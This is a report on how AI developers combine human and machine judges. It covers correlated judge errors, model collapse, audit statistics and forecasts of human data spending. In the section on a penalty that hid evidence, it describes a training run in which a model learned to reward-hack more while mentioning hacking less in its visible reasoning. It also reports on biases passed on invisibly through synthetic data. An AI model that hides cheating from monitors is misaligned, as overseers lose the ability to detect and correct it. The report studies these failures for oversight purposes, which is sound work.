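Judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking them to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, although the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members.

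Using models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. In Kohli's test, the three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from two different companies. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Consistent with this, the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right about 92% of the time but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

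Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels in the benchmarks. When a label is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and three judges each appear to be wrong 8% of the time. Even if their real mistakes are independent, their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.36. This matters most for the best judges, because wrong labels make up a larger part of their apparent errors.

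Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the machine panels. However, the comparison favors people because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A machine that avoided a mistake most people make would be marked wrong.

### Errors that pass between generations

Developers train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, so an error can outlast the model that first made it. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to an extreme case, in which each generation learns only from synthetic data. They introduced the term "model collapse" for the resulting decline, according to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

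Suppose a model estimates the average height in a country from 1,000 real measurements. It then generates 1,000 synthetic measurements around its estimate, and a second model learns from those alone. The second model's estimate includes the first one's error, plus a new error of about the same size. If each later model learns the same way, the expected squared error is twice the first model's in the second generation, three times in the third and ten times in the tenth.

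Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it. In the example, the second model would learn from 2,000 measurements, half of them real. The new error affects only half of the data, so it adds a quarter as much squared error as before. The next generation adds a ninth, and the total is

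1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

The squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original value, however many generations follow. By the tenth generation, it is 1.55 times the original, even though only 10% of the data is real. Keeping the original human data therefore matters more here than keeping its share of the total high.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the paper counts any lasting loss of accuracy as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether models keep getting worse. It also holds the total amount of data constant, so synthetic examples replace real ones. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that keeping the old data prevents collapse in well-behaved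 models, but that some models can still collapse.

The height example covers only random errors, and a steady bias is harder to contain. Suppose each generation's synthetic heights are 1 cm too high on average. If each new set replaces the old one, the tenth model's estimate is 9 cm too high. If developers keep all the data, including the human data, the estimate is only 1.9 cm too high, but the error keeps growing slowly with each generation, so somebody still has to find and remove the bias.

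A bias can also be invisible in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model, prompted to be obsessed with cats, continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their results, which included models from OpenAI and a small Qwen model, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a training technique that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, the effect may matter less for developers that train whole models. Where it does occur, reading the data won't reveal the bias, because the lists contain only numbers.

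OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

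The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality, where mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate during the same training. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as demonstrations, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5. It withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its replies mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4's did, although it never had a Nerdy setting.

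People noticed this problem before OpenAI's tests detected it. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count them. OpenAI then used its coding model, Codex, to compare outputs and find the reward responsible. Goblins are harmless and easy to spot, but a slight bias towards one political view or one company's products could spread in the same way and be much harder to see.

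### A penalty that hid the evidence

Developers and automatic monitors often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it cheated on a task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, describes how a mistake in training can make that reasoning less informative. In a small run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning as well as the answers.

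According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

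The grader penalised hacking that it could see in the model's written reasoning, so the model learned to hack more while writing about it less. A person who relied on that written reasoning would have missed the same cases.

### Which errors are independent?

A human and a machine judging together can catch an error only when one of them is right. Suppose a machine judge and a human auditor are each wrong about 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases, so the auditor disagrees with 80% of the machine's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases, and the auditor disagrees with only 40% of the machine's mistakes. A disagreement doesn't show which of them is right, so someone has to settle it.

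None of the studies above directly measured how much human and machine errors overlap, and Kohli calls mixed panels an open question. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from how each error arises.

| Error | People | Machine judges | Can combining them catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips from haste or tiredness | Common | Rare | Yes |
| Preference for an answer's position | Sometimes | Strong in some models | Mostly, if each sees its own random order |
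| Preference for similar models' outputs | No obvious reason for it | Yes | Yes |
| A repeated habit, such as goblins | Noticeable over many conversations | Rewarded by a faulty grader | Yes, if people see enough outputs |
| Liking for confident or flattering answers | Yes | Likely, if people's labels trained the judge | Often not |
| Mistakes in expert work | Common among generalists | Common in weaker judges | Only with a real expert or a reliable test |
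| Traits hidden in data, or silent hacks | Hard to see | Hard to see | No, if both read the same text |

The best evidence of shared errors comes from Wen and colleagues, who used simple tests as a reward for programs and designed them to match human raters' opinions. The test results had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters. The programs' actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. A reward model trained on hurried raters' labels would probably share their mistakes too, and asking more hurried raters to audit it would reveal few of them.

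There is also some evidence that a less accurate judge can add independent information. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models' errors correlated at about 0.4 with one another but only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best models alone reached 93.3%, so independence can't make up for a large gap in ability. The same probably applies to people. A doctor who checks medical answers without seeing the machine's verdict is likely to catch mistakes that a panel of similar models would miss, while a generalist with three minutes per answer may mostly add noise.

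## How few human labels are enough?

The number of human labels needed depends on whether they are for training or for checking. In training, a small number of well-chosen human labels can provide much of the benefit of a full set, because models generalise from examples. In checking, the audit sample has to be large enough to measure a machine judge's errors precisely, and machine judgments do little to reduce the sample size needed.

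### Choosing which labels to buy

Developers can save human labels by asking people only about the comparisons where their answers help most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called HyPER that sends each comparison to either a person or a model. They started with 10,000 comparisons that both people and a model had labelled, and trained reward models on many mixtures of the two kinds of label. They used the results to learn to predict how well a new mixture would work, then searched for the best one. The mixtures they chose produced better reward models than either kind of label alone. The saving was simulated, because people had already labelled all 10,000 comparisons. A developer would save money only by applying the learned rule to new comparisons.

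*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger project, in which human labels guided machine labelling. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets. In the first stage, which covered about 1 million of them, annotators checked some pairs and language models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. The language models were given similar human-labelled examples when they labelled these new pairs. After eight rounds, the second stage filtered the remaining pairs without human help. The team kept 26 million pairs. Its annotators therefore checked fewer than 2.5% of the original 40 million, although people had also made some of the public labels.

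Those few human checks had a large effect. In tests on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on what annotators had to work with. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the sets of pairs in this test already differed by up to 0.6. Those who also had notes on what the user wanted, a search engine, and language models to help check facts and code improved it by 3.2.

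Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested a budget that covers human labels for 20% of comparisons. Their method is meant for models that serve people with different preferences. A small model predicts which of two answers a particular person would choose, and three larger models do the same. If the small model gives an answer probability p and the larger models give it μ on average, the small model's expected squared error is

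μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Suppose the small model predicts a 90% chance that a tenant would choose the polite boiler letter. If the larger models predict a 30% chance, the expected error is 0.57 and it is worth asking the tenant. If they also predict 90%, the expected error is only 0.09. The method collects the labels that should remove the most error, and it can give extra weight to people whose preferences the small model predicts badly.

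With 20% of the true labels, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. An earlier selection method closed 50% to 59% with the same budget. The whole gap was probably only one or two points on a 100-point scale, though. The people and their preferences also came from a synthetic dataset, so each "human label" was the dataset's answer rather than a real person's. In a small follow-up, 13 real raters ranked responses written for 96 combinations of an invented person and a prompt. The model with 20% of the labels had about the same average rank as the fully labelled model but came first less often (27% of the time, compared with 38%).

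Developers can also choose pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, since a person's judgment adds little when one answer is obviously better. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated raters comparing 100 items of known quality. The usual method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat a chess-style tournament that used fewer than 2,500. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because developers usually compare a few answers to each of many prompts rather than 100 answers to one prompt.

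More labels won't help if they leave out something the developer needs to know. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no number of plain "A is better than B" labels can always identify the best model, because such labels don't record how much better A is. In the paper's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another polishes the wording of two other answers, so the second model wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Labelers reported that this took only 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice.

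### Correcting a machine judge

The simplest way to use human labels for checking is to measure a machine judge's average error and subtract it. Suppose a judge marks 100,000 boiler letters and passes 85% of them. A housing lawyer then grades another 500, which the judge also marks. The judge passes 40 letters that the lawyer rejects and rejects 10 that the lawyer passes. It therefore passes 30 more of the 500 letters than the lawyer does, which makes its pass rate 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 79% for all the letters.

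In general, let f be the judge's verdict on a letter (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and Y the lawyer's. The judge marks N letters, and both of them mark n more. Then

estimate = average of f over the N letters + average of (Y − f) over the n letters

If the lawyer's letters are a random sample, the expected value of the first average is the mean of f, and that of the second is the mean of Y minus the mean of f. These add up to the mean of Y, which is the pass rate the lawyer would have found by grading every letter. The result holds however bad the judge is. The method is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

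A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Since the two averages come from different letters, their variances add:

variance of the estimate = var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives var(Y − f) for yes-or-no verdicts as the rate of disagreement minus the square of the average error. In the example, var(Y − f) is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.096, and var(f) is 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.128. The table shows the resulting 95% margins of error.

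| Letters only the judge marks (N) | Letters the lawyer grades (n) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None (lawyer's grades alone) | 500 | ±3.6 points |
| 100,000 | 500 | ±2.7 points |
| 10 million | 500 | ±2.7 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

Having the machine judge mark a hundred times as many letters makes no visible difference, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors, and only the lawyer's 500 letters give information about those. The judge is still useful, because without it the lawyer would have to grade about 850 letters to get the same precision.

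The same correction can be used in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias. If 1,000 of 100,000 labels come from people, the other 99% are as biased as before. The paper's method instead has the AI label the human-labelled pairs as well, measures how much the training loss changes when the AI's labels replace the human ones, and subtracts that difference from the loss on the full AI-labelled set. In tests on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of short texts, this worked better than simply mixing the two kinds of labels and came close to training on all the available clean labels. In some of these tests, a model stood in for the human labelers.

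A correction can go out of date as the model improves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model is right half the time, this judge passes 60% of its answers, so the correction is minus 10 points. If training then raises the model's true score to 90%, the judge passes 84%, and the old correction gives 74%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend an older formula that keeps the two error rates separate:

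true score = (pass rate − rate of accepting wrong answers)/(1 − both error rates)

This gives (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60, which is the correct 90%. But the formula works only if the two error rates stay the same, and reward hacking can change them. Suppose the model is still right only half the time, but the judge now accepts 60% of its wrong answers. The pass rate is 75%, and the formula with the old error rates also puts the model's accuracy at 75% instead of 50%. Only new human labels would show that the judge's error rate had changed.

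### The limit on what a judge can save

In the boiler example, the judge made 500 human labels worth about 850. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large this gain can be for yes-or-no verdicts. Even with unlimited machine judgments, no unbiased method that relies on random samples can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

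where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then showed that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² is at most one half. The multiplier is therefore at most 2, which means that the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see where the half comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 90 of the 100 answers. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are correct answers that it rejects. Only half of the 20 answers it rejects are then wrong, so a person would have to check a rejected answer to know whether it is right. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. If the model and the judge are both right 99% of the time, the multiplier rises to 1.98, but it never reaches 2.

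A high agreement rate doesn't prevent the problem. As Dorner and colleagues show, a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time could still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Its ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

The limit has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of human labels by up to 4. Such a judge is plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model grades a weak one. In experiments with the leading models of 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that most multipliers were well below 2, and that they exceeded 2 only when the graded model was clearly weaker than the judge. Judges that gave probabilities instead of verdicts did somewhat better, but the multiplier stayed below 2 for the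 strongest models.

Newer models have not removed the limit. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) paired eight models as judges and test-takers in all 56 possible ways. For each pairing, they calculated how many human labels it would take to measure the judge's two error rates, and compared this with having people check the answers directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved any labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The largest saving, about 31%, came when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as a judge would have required four times as many human labels as a direct check. Since GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly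 as often.

These results partly depend on the choice of formula. Dorner and colleagues describe a version of the correction that gives a poor judge little weight, so with enough labels it is never worse than using the human labels alone. With very few labels it can be worse, because the weight is hard to estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that reports a corrected result only if it has at least 15 human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbots. None of the judges was accurate enough for their formula to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer.

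### What an audit costs

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a judge agrees with experts, and expects the answer to be about 90%. To estimate this to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, the number of labels needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.02² ≈ 865

An average can hide a rare but serious fault, such as a judge that passes a letter threatening the landlord with violence. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, the chance of missing it in n random cases is 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. The table assumes $100 per label, or about 36 minutes of an expert's time at the earlier estimate of $165 an hour for Mercor's customers.

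| Aim of the audit | Labels for one kind of task | Cost for one kind of task | Cost for 50 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 90% agreement to within 2 points | 865 | $86,500 | $4.3 million |
| See a fault that occurs once in 100 cases | 299 | $29,900 | $1.5 million |
| See a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases | 2,995 | $299,500 | $15 million |
| See a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases | 29,956 | $3.0 million | $150 million |

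None of these calculations depends on how many judgments the machine makes. A developer needs about 865 labels to estimate agreement whether the judge has made 5 million decisions or 5 billion. In the invented run, the 5 million AI comparisons cost $50,000, so the $15 million audit would cost 300 times as much.

The variety of tasks matters much more, because a judge can be reliable on tenancy letters and unreliable on drug doses. If the invented audit of 5,000 decisions is spread over 50 kinds of task, each kind gets 100 labels. For each kind, that gives a margin of error of about 6 points and only a 10% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports this difficulty in a real safety test. A person checked 200 of the judge's verdicts, which was enough to support its use overall but too few for reliable estimates in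 most categories.

The cost also depends on how often the judge changes. Earlier audits can become irrelevant when the judge is replaced or when the trained model finds new ways to exploit it. Four full audits a year would cost $60 million. A company that spends $1 billion a year on human data could afford that, but a small developer would struggle to.

The 50 kinds of task need separate audits only if each might have its own faults. A single sample of 3,000 would probably catch a fault that affects all of them equally, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. Developers can also reduce the number of labels by grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, 200 labels chosen this way estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 points. Simple random sampling would give an error of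 about 2.8 points, so the method needs roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error. Taking the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most of the labels went to small groups.

For rare faults, a screening model can save far more labels. Suppose one in 1,000 cases is faulty, and the model flags 2% of all cases, including 90% of the faulty ones. About 4.5% of the flagged cases are then faulty, and an expert needs to read only 66 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault. But the expert never sees the faults that the screening model misses, which may be the same ones the judge misses, so some of the audit still has to be random.

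### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Suppose instead that experts are wrong in 5% of cases, and that the judge agrees with them 90% of the time. If the judge is right in every case the experts get wrong, expert mistakes cause half of the disagreements and the judge's true accuracy is 95%. If the judge repeats every expert mistake, it is wrong in those cases and in all the disagreements, so its true accuracy is 85%. More labels of the same quality would shrink the 2-point margin of error but not this 10-point range.

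Human mistakes cause even more trouble in a search for rare faults. If experts overlook half of the faulty cases they read, the sample has to double to about 6,000 cases, which raises the cost of the audit from $15 million to $30 million. If they also raise a false alarm in one case in 100, they will flag about 60 sound cases along with 3 faulty ones, and someone will have to examine every flagged case again.

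Disagreement between people also limits what an audit can prove. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, a machine judge agreed with human annotators on 82.6% of judgments, while the annotators agreed with one another on 79.3%. When a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, single human labels can't show whether it is better or worse than a person. The annotators had also seen the judge's evidence before they answered, which may have raised their agreement with the judge.

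Having several people label each case helps if their mistakes are independent. If each expert is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time, at three times the price. But people can agree with one another and still apply a different standard from the one the developer wants. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one machine judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, depending on which quality they were rating, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

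Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. Larger judges agreed more with the experts, but a judge 64 times the size of the smallest still showed almost no agreement with the crowdworkers. Both groups received the same instructions, although the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right. A developer who audited this judge with 3,000 crowdworker labels would have concluded with high statistical confidence that it was useless, but would have found it reasonably good with 3,000 expert labels.

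## How may the human share change by 2030?

People will almost certainly make a smaller share of judgments in 2030 than in 2026, because the number of machine judgments is growing much faster. It is harder to predict what fraction of their judgment budgets developers will spend on people, or how many of the standards people will still write. Even OpenAI's forecasts of its own data spending have changed greatly.

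### Forecasts and their record

OpenAI expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The projection dates from autumn 2024, although PC Gamer presents it as new. *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, by Siegler, discusses the same documents just after OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round. The $500 million must be for 2024, because Siegler quotes a description of the $14 billion loss as nearly triple "this year's expected loss", and Fortune (2024) put the expected loss for 2024 at $5 billion.

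PC Gamer suggested that the falling cost could mean more training on AI-generated data. But about a year later, OpenAI expected its spending on experts and reinforcement learning environments to rise from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The 2030 amount is 40 times the earlier figure for the end of the decade. The two categories differ, since training data can include licensed text and environments include software, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

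The $8 billion could be just as wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* compares three sets of OpenAI's projections. In early 2025 the company expected to burn about $11 billion of cash in 2028. It raised this to $47 billion later that year and to $85 billion in early 2026. The forecast for 2030 stayed at a surplus of around $40 billion, perhaps because investors want to see a profit by then.

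AI developers may spend as much on human work through Mercor in 2030 as they did in 2026, even if their share of its revenue falls as far as the company forecasts. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects startups and large businesses to bring in more revenue than developers of foundation models by 2028, and expects those developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91% in early 2026. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, so developers were paying it about $1.8 billion a year. A third of its 2030 revenue would exceed that amount if the total were above $5.5 billion. Mercor expects to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, and would then need to grow about 18% a year to reach $5.5 billion in 2030.

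Mercor's forecast of its profit margins matters more for the human share. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The cost of delivering its services, mostly payments to contractors, would then fall from 67% of revenue to 44% by 2030. Of every $1 million that a developer recorded as spending on human data with Mercor that year, people would receive at most $440,000. Mercor was raising money when it made these forecasts, so it had an incentive to be optimistic about margins and new customers.

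Others expect the vendors' boom to end. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo argues that the vendors have no lasting advantage over competitors and that their "moment in the sun" may soon pass. The boom could end without any fall in the use of human judgment, because developers can hire the same experts directly. Barber and Denain found that developers were already doing more of this work in-house.

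Demand for vendors still looks strong in late 2026. Foody announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers.

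According to ForkLog, the data vendor Labelbox told The Information that it expected rates for top experts to reach $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months. In the October 2026 rates from PYMNTS, software engineers were below that range and civil rights attorneys were far above it, so a single forecast for all top experts is a poor guide to pay in any one profession.

The broadest check on AI forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of them. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the standing of a Millennium Prize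 problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems in September 2026, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Together, these results suggest that models may be able to write good tasks and rubrics sooner than most people expect, but developers could take longer to trust them to do it.

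### A simple projection

A projection needs only a starting point and four rates of change. Odds, the ratio of human judgments to machine judgments, are the easiest measure to work with. The invented run had 100,000 human comparisons and 5.64 million machine judgments, so its odds were 0.0177, which is a human share of 1.7%.

Let h be the yearly growth factor for the number of human judgments and m the one for machine judgments. After t years,

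odds by count = starting odds × (h/m)^t

For spending, let a be the yearly change in the price of a human judgment and b the change for a machine judgment. Then

odds by spending = starting odds × (h/m × a/b)^t

To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus the odds.

Suppose human judgments grow by a factor of 1.5 each year and machine judgments by a factor of 5. The ratio of human to machine judgments would then shrink by a factor of 0.3 each year, or 0.0081 over four years. It would fall from 0.0177 in 2026 to 0.00014 in 2030, when the human share by count would be about 0.014%. Contractors would still make about 506,000 comparisons in 2030, five times as many as in 2026, while machines would make 3.5 billion judgments.

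The human share of spending on judgment changes much less. In the invented run, people received $3 million and machine judges cost $82,000, a ratio of 36.6. If human prices rise by 10% a year and machine prices fall by 60%, the ratio of human to machine prices grows by a factor of 1.1/0.4, or 2.75, each year. The ratio of human to machine judgments is multiplied by 0.3 each year, so the spending ratio is multiplied by 2.75 × 0.3, or 0.825. After four years the spending ratio would be 17, and people would still receive about 94% of the money. The developer would then spend $22 million on people and $1.3 million on machine judges.

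These rates are guesses, but each has some support. OpenAI plans to raise its spending on experts and environments from $1 billion to $8 billion in five years, which is growth of 52% a year. If prices rise by 10% a year, the number of judgments would multiply by about 1.4 each year. Machine prices have fallen by more than 60% a year for developers willing to switch to a cheaper judge. For example, the price of judging a pair of summaries fell from 6 cents in 2023 to 0.06 cents in 2026.

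Rising spending drives the growth in machine judgments. OpenAI expects its training costs to double from $32 billion in 2026 to around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. If a developer also doubled its spending on machine judges while the price per judgment fell by 60%, it could buy five times as many judgments. Developers have good reason to spend more on them. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for 18 months of flagship releases and drew its gains from later training and more reinforcement learning.

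The starting point of 1.7% in 2026 is uncertain because no leading developer publishes its own human share. If people made 17% of a real developer's judgments that year, the same growth rates would lead to 0.17% in 2030. The projection also assumes that the number of expert tasks grows at the same rate as the number of contractor comparisons. If developers bought many more tasks and fewer comparisons, the human share of judgments would fall further, but the human share of spending would fall less.

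### Which assumptions matter most?

The table changes one yearly rate at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the yearly rates | Human share by count, 2030 | Human share of spending on judgment, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.014% | 94% |
| Human judgments halve | 0.0002% | 17% |
| Human judgments stay level | 0.003% | 77% |
| Human judgments double | 0.05% | 98% |
| Machine judgments grow 3 times | 0.1% | 99% |
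| Machine judgments grow 10 times | 0.0009% | 51% |
| Human prices fall 20% | 0.014% | 83% |
| Human prices rise 25% | 0.014% | 97% |
| Machine prices fall 80% | 0.014% | Over 99% |
| Machine prices stay level | 0.014% | 30% |

The human share by count is tiny in every row. Doubling any of the four yearly factors multiplies or divides the odds by 16 over four years, so the factor whose estimate could be furthest off matters most. Expert pay is unlikely to change by more than about a quarter a year, but the price of a machine judgment could easily fall by 80%. It could also easily stay the same, because a developer can spend the savings on a judge that reasons for longer.

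The price and number of machine judgments are also linked, since developers buy more when the price falls. The important figure is their product, total spending on machine judges. That spending would have to grow about fourfold every year, from $82,000 to $22 million, to match spending on people by 2030.

Machine judging could become much more expensive than in the invented run, where grading an attempt costs five cents and producing it costs $7.50. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judge needed as many chips as the model in training. Suppose spending on compute for attempts doubles every year, reaching $77 million in 2030, and a developer then spends as much on judging attempts as on producing them. People would receive only 22% of the money spent on judgment, even though the developer would be paying them seven times as much in total as in 2026.

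The wider spending share, which includes compute for the attempts, falls under nearly any assumption. In the original projection, where compute doubles every year, it falls from 38% to 22%. OpenAI's plans also suggest a fall, though from a lower starting share. The Decoder reports that the company expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030. If that covers 2026 to 2030, an average of about $114 billion a year would remain for the last three years, and $8 billion for experts and environments would be about 7% of the two combined. In 2025, the share was about 10%, based on $1 billion for experts and environments and Barber and Denain's figures for research compute. The training and data plans date from different times, and OpenAI may have raised its data plans since then.

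### What could change the rates

The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for public models. Most forecasters expected models to reach three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that they did so in April.

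This trend pushes human spending down on shorter tasks and up on longer ones. A model that can do several days of expert work can probably write a decent task and rubric for shorter work. But tasks at the limit of what models can do become more expensive for people to make. At $165 an hour, an expert who solves a 27-hour task once, just to check that it is possible, costs about $4,500, more than twice the top of the usual price range for a whole task. After ten more months of the same trend, the limit would be about 185 hours and the check would cost about $31,000. Developers would probably buy few tasks at that price and look for other ways to get them.

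One of those ways is to record people's ordinary work. An OpenAI executive has privately predicted that "the entire economy" will become an "RL machine", in which models learn from records of doctors, lawyers and other professionals at work, according to ForkLog. Such records are already sold in China. The business news site Huxiu reported in November 2026 that a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a full record of a piece of work for about 10,000. The people in these records supply examples but don't judge the model's output. Spending on human data could therefore stay high while spending on human judgment fell.

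Developers are also becoming more careful buyers of data. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on each dataset they buy by training a model with and without it, and have blacklisted some vendors whose data turned out to be a mess. Such testing should reduce spending on bad human work, including work that contractors have secretly passed to a chatbot. It could also raise spending on good experts if it shows that their work improves models.

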